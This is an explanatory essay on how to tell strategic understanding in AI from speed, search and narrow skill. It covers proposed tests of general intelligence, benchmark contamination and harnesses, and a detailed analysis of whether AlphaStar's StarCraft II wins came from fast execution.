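# Testing AI for general intelligence: telling strategic understanding from speed and narrow skill

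## What is strategic understanding, and how does it differ from speed and narrow skill?

Strategic understanding means knowing what drives a contest well enough to keep making good choices when the contest changes. The contest can be a board game, a video game, a negotiation or a crisis between states. Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on such contests since the chess programs of the 1950s, partly because a contest with a winner is easy to score. Some now also treat the results as evidence of general intelligence, the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including ones the system wasn't prepared for.

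A win is weak evidence for that, though, because several different things can produce one, and they can't be told apart from the final score.

### Four ways to win

A program that beats a strong player may have had the better plan. For example, it may have given up a province to keep an ally who later decided the war. But it may also have won with an ordinary plan and better *execution*, which means carrying out moves quickly and accurately, as distinct from choosing them. Execution hardly matters in chess, where moving a piece faster doesn't make the move better, but it matters a great deal in real-time games, where both sides act at once and without pauses. Critics questioned how much AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time war game StarCraft II, owed its wins to execution.

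*Search* can also win games. To search is to examine possible future moves and replies before choosing. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead means 900 positions and looking four ahead means 810,000, which a computer gets through in a moment. A program that examines enough positions can find a winning line without any general idea of why the line wins. (People think ahead too, so it's debatable how far search replaces understanding and how far it is a part of it.)

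A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer on the usual cases of a test without the ability that the test should measure. In a small example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it dropped to guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. Testing it on more pictures in the old layout would not have exposed this. The researchers also repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats barely see, but were actually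 smelling the paint.

Execution, search and shortcuts can each produce *narrow competence*, which is high performance on one task or family of tasks that does not carry over to others.

### How a program chooses a move

Most modern game-playing systems contain a *policy*, a component that takes a position and returns a move, or a list of moves with probabilities, without looking ahead. A person playing one-minute chess does something similar. Many systems then add search. The policy supplies a few candidate moves, the program tries each of them on an internal board, the policy supplies replies, and another trained component estimates which side is better off at the end of each line. The program plays the move whose lines turned out best. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go this way. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that a strong move does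 not reveal how the system arrived at it.

A system often learns its policy through *self-play*, in which it trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. It starts with nearly random moves. After each batch of games, an algorithm adjusts the network to make moves that led to wins more likely, and the improved version plays the next batch. Self-play is attractive because it needs no human examples, but the system practises only the situations its own copies produce. If no copy ever tries some unusual plan, the policy gets no training in how to counter it.

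Researchers usually report the resulting strength as an *Elo rating*, a scale that chess players have used since the 1960s. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a player rated 200 points above its opponent, the exponent is -0.5, 10^(-0.5) is about 0.32, and the expected score is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Ratings are based on results within one pool of players, so they may not accurately predict results against an opponent from outside it.

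### What more than winning would count?

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe robust competence as the ability to succeed reliably across varied situations, and note that it can have very different sources. Achilles wins fights mostly through reflexes, strength and endurance, while Kepler predicts the planets' movements because he has grasped the shape of their orbits. Both are robustly competent, but only Kepler's competence rests mainly on understanding, by which Queloz and Beckmann mean having a mental model, an internal representation of how the parts of a domain depend on one another. Two agents with the same track record can differ in understanding, and the difference shows when they face new cases or "what if" questions.

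They also formalise the idea. Let L(M) be the number of bits needed to store a model M, and L(D|M) the number of further bits needed to record the data D given the model. The second quantity measures how much the data still surprise someone who has the model. A learner wants a low L(D_future|M), but it can't train on future data, so in practice it minimises L(D_past|M) + λL(M), where λ sets how strongly it prefers simple models. A rule can make past data unsurprising without making future data any less surprising, so a player might follow a rule that explains a hundred past wins and still lose the next match.

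The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the everyday example of mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. Philosophers including Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Stephen Grimm connect understanding with abilities like these. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa accept that understanding involves such abilities but deny that they are special, because ordinary knowledge also requires abilities. A tester can look for these abilities whichever view is right.

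A more fundamental dispute is whether behaviour is enough for understanding. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is just practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part that matters. Queloz and Beckmann disagree with both, because competence concerns what an agent achieves, while understanding concerns how its mind works. The classic example supporting their view is John Searle's Chinese room, which Freeborn discusses in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). A person who reads no Chinese follows a rule book so well that the written answers pass for a native speaker's, but Searle says this person still does not understand Chinese. More evidence may not settle such arguments. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI to differing criteria, with one camp looking for successful performance and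 the other for the right internal processes.

Defining strategic understanding by what survives a change of conditions gives experimenters something to test without settling whether understanding requires an inner model. Anyone who thinks it does can treat the behaviour as evidence of one, though it is probably weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. Queloz and Beckmann argue that consistently predicting, explaining and answering what-if questions is difficult without a mental model, but they limit the claim to "at least for human agents". A machine with an enormous memory might get further without one by storing cases.

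### Four checks and two players

Experimenters can change the conditions in four main ways: equalize speed, change the opponent, change the rules, or ask what would happen if one fact were different. An invented example shows what each adds.

In an imagined real-time war game, two states fight over a valley. Both feed their armies along a single road that crosses a river at one bridge, and an army that goes hungry for long enough surrenders. Two programs, Ash and Birch, each win 70 games in 100 against the same pool of equally rated opponents, which puts both about 147 Elo points above the pool. Both usually seize the bridge early. Ash does it because it has learned that hungry armies lose. Birch has learned only to send its whole army to the bridge in the opening seconds, faster than any person could respond.

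With both programs capped at the command rate of a good human player, Ash wins 67 games in 100 and Birch wins 52. So some of Birch's earlier success came from fast execution. But because Birch still wins more than half its games, a tester who stopped here might conclude that it understands the game reasonably well and has only lost its speed advantage.

Ash and Birch then face a new opponent, which fills its granaries before the fighting starts and does not defend the bridge. Ash raids the granaries and wins 61 games in 100. Birch takes the bridge, waits for a surrender that never comes, and wins 15. This gap could still come from one unlucky match-up, so the test should change the rules as well. The river now freezes halfway through the game, so that armies and carts can cross anywhere, and every player gets the same notice of the change. Ash moves its troops off the bridge, cuts the road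 further back, and wins 63. Birch keeps guarding the bridge, which no longer matters, and wins 22.

For the what-if check, the tester takes 40 saved positions in which attacking the bridge is the right move and copies each one, changing a single fact. In the copies, the rival has ten weeks of grain in store, so the attack is pointless. A language model can answer the what-if question in words. For other programs, the tester loads both versions and compares the moves. Ash switches targets in 35 of the 40 pairs, and Birch does so in one.

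The checks can mislead. A new rule may make a game harder for everybody, so a drop in score is hard to interpret until people have taken the altered test too. A pass is also weaker evidence if the change was not new to the system. If Ash had met thousands of grain-hoarders in training, its 61 wins would show only that it had learned another routine.

### When the player is a language model

A language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text, so it cannot move a game piece by itself. To play, it needs a *harness*, the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), which presents 70 small text games with hidden rules, describes about the simplest kind. The harness sends the model the task description and the game's opening state. The model returns one legal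 action. The harness applies it, adds the new state to the conversation and prompts the model again, until the game ends.

Other harnesses do much more, and the score then reflects both the model and the harness. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes on puzzles where a model must draw a path across a grid under hidden rules. A score of 100 means solving the first five levels about as efficiently as people who worked out the rules for themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 11.3 in a minimal harness that gave it only the raw picture. It scored 30.6 when the harness supplied the board as text, a record of recent attempts and a place to keep guesses about the rules. It scored 68.1 in Prime-Agent, a harness that lets the model write and run code.

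It was the same model each time. When the researchers counted only the levels where the model had produced the winning moves without code, the 68.1 shrank to 4.4. Most of the credited levels involved a program that searched for a solution or generated one, so a good deal of that score was search, in the sense in which a chess engine searches. (Ning and colleagues warn against reading 4.4 as the score the model would have got with no code at all, because solutions to later levels may build on earlier ones.)

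The effect disappeared on the hardest DiG-bench games, where Battleday and colleagues found that Opus 5 did no better in Prime-Agent than in the simple loop. There is still a theoretical reason to credit the model and the harness separately. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a harness may be unable to represent the whole computation.

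### Reading a score

Even with the harness fixed, a language model's training data may contain the test's questions, answers or closely related material, which is called *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: files that web crawlers pick up, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice sets that resemble the test, and developers who add the questions on purpose. Paraphrases and translations also count, so deleting exact copies does not solve the problem. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes material from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split question set.

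Training on test questions can raise a model's scores considerably. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on a mixture of clean examples and three copies of the tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 21.7% to 40%. But training on 1.2 million clean examples produced an even higher average, 61.2%, so a high score alone doesn't reveal contamination. Because so many chess games have been published, changing a rule is useful both for testing transfer and for removing some of the benefit of memory.

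A score also needs a point of comparison. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same test under stated conditions, and those conditions matter a lot. For each of the 70 games in DiG-bench, at least one person won on the first attempt. The players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, and the instructions encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. The result shows that people can beat the games, which is all Battleday and colleagues wanted to establish, but it doesn't show how a typical person would do, or how anyone would do in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report how many people took part, how they performed, and how their conditions differed from the AI system's. A strategy test could use the same rule, particularly for thinking time.

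The last term, *construct validity*, comes from psychology and means the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model tests from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, while 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. One way to look for such evidence is to compare scores across tests, since a test's scores should correlate with those from tests of the same ability and much less with those from tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this idea to 56 tests. One of them, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking of models was closer to the reasoning tests' rankings than to those of the other bias tests. A strategy game could have the same problem.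 If it ranks models in nearly the same order as a programming test, and its harness lets them run code, it may well be measuring programming.

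## Which tests of general intelligence have been proposed, and what does each one count?

Proposed tests of general intelligence differ mainly in what they measure. Some measure how many kinds of task a system can do. Others measure its speed, its ability to invent, or how little practice it needs to get good at something new. A program that wins a strategy game by examining millions of positions a second can do very well by one of these standards and badly by another.

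### Chess and conversation

Chess was an early candidate for a test of general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program called NSS, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. The case for chess was that people who play it well plan ahead, judge positions, study books and learn from their mistakes, so a machine that played well would presumably have to do these things too.

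In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions per second and credits its "brute force computing power". But Deep Blue didn't rely on speed alone. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, recalls in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after the machine lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team built in a lot more knowledge about what makes a position good or bad. People had supplied that knowledge, though, and it applied only to chess.

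Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also serve for other things. A machine's builders can give it the skill directly. Chollet accepts that Deep Blue's success involved intelligence, but attributes that intelligence to the engineers. This is his answer to some people's objection that critics change the standard, deciding that a task never required intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make a similar point: if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

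In Alan Turing's 1950 test, judges hold typed conversations, and a computer passes if they can't reliably tell it from a person. The judges can ask about anything, so the test rewards breadth, but it also rewards resemblance to people. A machine may need to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, which makes superhuman speed a handicap. The result also depends on the judge. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. A machine with an enormous table of prepared answers could also pass, which raises the disputed question of whether behaviour is enough to establish intelligence.

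### Doing well in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any machine, however unlike a person. In words, theirs is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze or a war game, with the opponents counted as part of the environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the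 weight 2^(-K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

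By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence. Its expected reward in chess is high, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to high reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not include computing time. The environment waits for each move, so an agent that takes a century per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond. They left computing time out on purpose, and call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They do count how quickly an agent learns from data, because an agent loses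 reward while it is still finding out what works.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches without limit through every environment it might be in and every possible future before it acts. Deep Blue therefore loses points here only because its search was useless outside chess, not because it relied on search.

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can run the definition as a test. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs to serve as environments and weighting an agent's scores by the programs' lengths. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. More seriously, K depends on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this in 2007 but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors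 and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The weights also make the score a poor measure of strategic understanding. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. A war among several states would surely need a much longer description, so even an excellent performance in it would hardly change the total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

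### Learning from little

Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his paper, thinks a test should also look at how a system acquired its skill. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. His extreme example is a program that responds to each new situation by finding the most similar one in its memory and repeating the action stored there. Because a video game can produce unlimited training data, the program could store enough situations to master any game, but it would have learned almost nothing useful elsewhere.

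His formula gives credit for skill only in proportion to how efficiently the system acquired it. Leaving out the weights, each task contributes:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that can't be worked out from the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training, taken together. The full formula also multiplies by the value the tester puts on the task, averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill, and then averages over all the tasks.

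Suppose two programs reach a skill of 1 at a new game. For both, the generalization difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1. One program needs 0.3 of experience and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The other has to see the same lesson many times, so it needs 1.1 of experience and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A program with the winning strategy built in would score about zero, however well it played, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

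Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at -0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both points labels everything above zero "true". The next point, at -0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program, which stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one, labels the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can mean keeping information that seemed useless in the past. This makes him warier of the simplest explanation than Legg and Hutter are.

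Neither definition counts speed, though. Chollet says others might add computing time, response time and energy to his formula, but he includes none of them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. This probably doesn't conflict with Chollet's view, since he presents his definition as a useful one, not the only true one. Applying the definition to language models is a more serious problem, because nobody can say exactly how much of a task's solution a model has already absorbed from its training text. For a game as widely discussed as chess, a model's priors are presumably large.

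Chollet's puzzle collection, ARC, is meant to test general intelligence with tasks that need almost no acquired knowledge. The puzzles require only a few basic concepts that he takes to be innate in people, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, applies the same idea to unfamiliar games.

### Ten abilities, one of them speed

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory,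 long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

Speed counts for 10%, split equally among ten parts that include reading quickly, reacting to a signal, and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The three parts closest to strategy are planning (1%), working out what other people believe (2%), and adapting to unstated rules (1%), which together count for 4%. Politics appears mostly as factual questions, such as the role of Iran's Guardian Council or the aims of the Congress of Vienna. A system could answer these without knowing how a government would react to a threat.

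The published scores, now out of date, are 27% for GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for GPT-5 (2025). Both models got 3 of the 10 percentage points for speed and none for long-term memory storage. GPT-5 could have gained seven points on this scale just by becoming faster.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would collect nine points, even though it couldn't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total can hide such a failure, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the psychological theory doesn't settle how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them or where to put the pass mark, so researchers make those choices themselves. *The Rise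 and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an alternative called "Levels of AGI", which separates depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth.

Counting speed is also a problem because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware, and a faster chip doesn't make its choices wiser. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate, so a quick person is somewhat likely to do well on the other tests too. Treating speed as a sign of general ability in machines could repeat the mistake about chess.

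### Learning a job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI test. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, which an AI system or a skilled professional carries out on an ordinary computer with internet access. The assignment might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional. Ng says developers tune their systems to published tests, at least indirectly. They can't do that with this test because the judge doesn't reveal the assignment in advance.

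The test rewards learning on the job, and potentially breadth. But each assignment covers only one job, so the test's generality depends on how many assignments the judges set and how varied those assignments are. Like Turing's test, it also depends on the judges themselves. It counts speed wherever the job does. An operator who can read a customer's whole file in a tenth of a second might match a skilled person despite having worse judgement, and the final result wouldn't show whether speed or judgement had made the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

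### Inventing a game or a theory

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested two tests of invention. In an interview in early 2025, he noted that a system could play Go at world-champion level and asked whether one could invent Go. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said a system that could do this would be AGI.

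It is easy to invent a game but hard to tell whether it is good. Go has simple rules, and players have kept finding new depth in it for generations. An examiner can't wait that long to judge a new game. The examiner could have programs play it against themselves and check that stronger players keep beating weaker ones, but this would measure only part of what people admire in Go.

The relativity test has a clear answer but is hard to set up. Modern models have been trained on many texts about relativity, so the examiners need to train a new one on old text, which is scarce. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* page describes one such model, with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and about 40 billion tokens, or word fragments, of books and newspapers from before 1905. That is small by current standards, so if the model failed, its size might be the reason. Keeping later knowledge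 out is also hard. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* page notes that the standard version of a related model had some text from after 1900 in its training data, so the pre-1900-only model starts from a different base.

Even in a clean test, examiners who ask a system for a better theory of gravity help it by choosing the question. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the skill AI most lacks in physics is posing the right questions and inventing the right principles. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models have no mechanism for producing new explanatory hypotheses, and uses general relativity as the example because Einstein had so few observations to go on. Progress in mathematics doesn't directly refute this argument, since Zahavy already accepts that AI is rapidly mastering formal proof.

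Passing this test would be very strong evidence that a system can invent, but failing it would be only weak evidence that the system lacks general intelligence, because nearly every person would fail too. The test also fits poorly with Hassabis's own definition of AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, since a machine could conceivably derive general relativity and still be very bad at negotiating a ceasefire.

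| Test | Breadth | Speed | Efficient learning | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess match | No | Yes, through faster search | No | No |
| Turing's test | Yes, in conversation | No, too much gives the machine away | No | Only if the judge asks for it |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes | No | Yes | Only where it earns reward |
| Chollet | Within the chosen tasks | No | Yes | Only where a task needs it |
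| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes, 10% | A little | Very little |
| Ng | If the assignments vary | If the job rewards it | Yes | If the job needs it |
| Hassabis's relativity test | No | No | Partly | Yes |

### Why geopolitics looks like a good test

None of these proposals gives much weight to understanding a conflict among several parties who hide what they want. This has led to another idea, testing whether a system can model a geopolitical situation, but it remains informal, with no agreed task or pass mark.

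In an invented case, Arland moves two divisions to its border with Belmark a month before an Arland election. Arland might be preparing to invade, bluffing to improve its position in trade talks, or putting on a show for voters. Corland, Belmark's ally, has to decide whether to send troops, based partly on what it thinks Arland expects it to do. A system that understood the situation could identify what each government probably wants, and how its answer would change if the election were a year away.

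Ten states form 45 pairs, and if each pair can be either friendly or hostile, there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible alignments. That number alone doesn't put the problem beyond a machine. Go also has a vast number of positions, and programs mastered it because its rules are exact and they could play as many practice games as they needed.

The lack of a simulator is therefore a better argument for using geopolitics as a test. Self-play needs a program that works out what follows from each move. The rules of chess make this possible, but nobody has such a program for a border crisis. Researchers could write one, but it would contain their own theory of how states behave, and a system trained in it might learn only that theory. Real crises are also few and differ in important ways, so developers can't fill Chollet's lookup table with millions of examples. Fast reactions also help less,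 since governments often have days to decide, although a machine could still use the time to read far more than any adviser.

### Why it is hard to score

The features that make geopolitics attractive as a test also make it hard to mark. Crises are few, so luck is difficult to rule out. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions about crises, each equally likely to go either way, and is right 60% of the time. A tester would need about 200 independent crises to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the adviser isn't guessing. Lopsided questions also allow an easy shortcut, since someone who always predicts that there will be no war this month will nearly always be right.

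A good outcome doesn't prove good judgement. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note the first twelve times, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A sensible player who learns the pattern therefore dies, while someone who fails to notice it may survive. Similarly, a government may avoid a war despite terrible advice. Nobody can see what would have followed from a different choice, and even the participants' intentions may stay secret until the archives open, if they ever do.

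Testers could use past crises, where more of the facts are known, but a language model has probably read how they ended. Future crises avoid that problem, but testers would have to wait a long time for the outcomes. Experts could grade the reasoning instead of the outcome, but they often disagree, and they might reward an answer for sounding like their own. Geopolitics also depends heavily on acquired knowledge of history and institutions, which Chollet wants to keep out of a fair test.

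A machine may be able to understand a crisis without the planning, social insight and general knowledge that people use, through a shortcut nobody has thought of. Assuming that it needs those abilities risks repeating the mistake about chess. Crisis simulations let researchers repeat a situation and change one fact at a time, but the rules are invented. Forecasting tournaments use real events, but they test predictions and not whether a system can choose a good move.

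## How much of a win in a real-time game comes from acting faster?

A video game is much easier to score than a border crisis because the software determines the winner and can record every command. But after DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in December 2018, people who had recordings of the games still argued for months about whether it won because of its plans or its speed.

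In a StarCraft II match, each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which pay for more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players can see the enemy only near their own units and buildings. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". They have to do both at once, so speed matters. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives in a minute.

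### Ten wins in December

AlphaStar is a neural network that chooses each command based on everything it has observed in the game so far. It learned first by imitating recorded human games, then by playing against other versions of itself in a league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it does not rely on search, so search can't explain its wins. Researchers disagree about whether its policy reasons about causes, but the debate in 2019 was mostly about execution.

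On 12 December AlphaStar won all five games against Dario Wünsch (TLO). TLO normally plays Zerg, one of the game's three races, but had to play this match as Protoss. According to Synced (2019), he had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and rated himself "not pro level" with it. A week later AlphaStar also won all five games against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), which was a much better test because he specialises in Protoss.

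DeepMind expected questions about speed. Its January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that the system averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, with an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observing and acting. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, called its speed "on the slow side of human players". DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better macro and micro decisions, not through faster clicking, faster reactions or its direct connection to the game.

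Five days later, DeepMind clarified on its graph that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

### Why the averages misled

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) analyzes the game recordings for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. (DeepMind's averages cover more games.) MaNa was also faster at his peak, reaching 615 APM over his fastest five seconds, compared with AlphaStar's 495.

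But the two players were doing different things at their peaks. MaNa reached 615 early in the game by rapidly switching his selection between his workers and his main building, without giving either a new order. Commands like these, which change little or nothing, are called spam clicks. AlphaStar reached 495 in the battle that probably decided the game, while steering its army into MaNa's base, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable units and lifting others off the ground to disable them.

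To see how much spam clicks can distort APM, Korzekwa played two matches against the game's built-in opponent, one normally and one with lots of pointless commands. He averaged 50 APM in the first and 130 in the second, and did about equally well in both. Holding down a key can also inflate APM. Serral, one of the best players in the world, once kept up 600 APM for ten seconds, but about a third of those 100 commands came from holding down a key to produce more soldiers.

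Korzekwa therefore separated combat from everything else. He took 15 recordings of professional matches, most of them involving players with a reputation for speed, and measured the players' peak actions per minute (APM) over five seconds. Dividing that figure by 12 gives the number of commands in those five seconds.

| Five-second peak | APM | Commands in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MaNa in game 2, outside combat | 615 | 51 |
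| Professionals outside combat, commonly | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| AlphaStar in game 2, in combat | 495 | 41 |
| Professionals in combat, usually | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Lowest combat peak found for a winning professional | 215 | 18 |

In the fights that mattered, AlphaStar gave at least a dozen more commands in five seconds than professionals usually manage. In the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found 14 cases of AlphaStar averaging over 400 APM for five seconds of combat, and every game it won included a peak of nearly 500 or more. Some professionals had higher combat peaks than the table shows, but those included orders to workers and factories. He could not confidently say that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on fighting alone.

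These figures leave out part of AlphaStar's advantage. A person has to move a mouse to the right spot, while AlphaStar sent the game the exact coordinates and the identity of each unit, so it could not misclick. It also saw the whole map at once, apart from the areas hidden from both players. MaNa had to move a camera and could see only one screenful at a time, which makes it very hard to control fights in several places. Irpan, a blogger with a background in machine learning, describes a game in which MaNa sent in Dark Templars, which are invisible apart from a faint shimmer. As soon as they came into range, AlphaStar started building units that could detect them. Its data listed the Dark Templars and their positions, so it didn't need to notice a shimmer.

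DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed. According to Irpan, the limits were 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, 400 over any fifteen and 300 over any minute, or totals of 50, 100 and 300 actions. These limits still allowed 50 actions in one second if none followed in the next four. The game's counter counts some actions more than once, so spectators sometimes saw 900 or even 1,500 APM on the screen.

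Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but he was less sure than many of DeepMind's critics. He isn't an expert player, he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, a large error for a five-second measurement. An error like that could easily spoil one comparison, but it probably doesn't explain 14 bursts in five games. MaNa thought AlphaStar won because of how it controlled its units.

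### Slower versions of AlphaStar

On 24 January 2019, MaNa played another version of AlphaStar live. This version had to move a camera and could see only about one screenful in detail, and it lost. MaNa kept threatening AlphaStar's base with a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept sending its whole army back and forth in response instead of leaving a few suitable units at home.

The earlier wins may have depended on seeing the whole map, but this version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa notes that agents with that little training lost 94% of their games against the December agents. A third possibility is that every version had the same weakness and MaNa needed six games to find it. Korzekwa favours the first two explanations. DeepMind said that a camera version came close to the unrestricted one on its internal ratings, but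 those ratings came only from games between programs.

A later experiment by Vinyals and colleagues better isolates the effect of the camera. It compared agents trained only to imitate people. One that saw the whole map beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time, and one that used the camera beat it 87% of the time.

For the version described in its paper, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use the camera and allowed it at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier limit of 50. According to DeepMind's October post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target make up one action for AlphaStar but can count as three in the game. So the game could count 22 actions as 66, or 792 actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to respond to a frame, on top of the time it chose to wait before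 looking again, which averaged 370 milliseconds.

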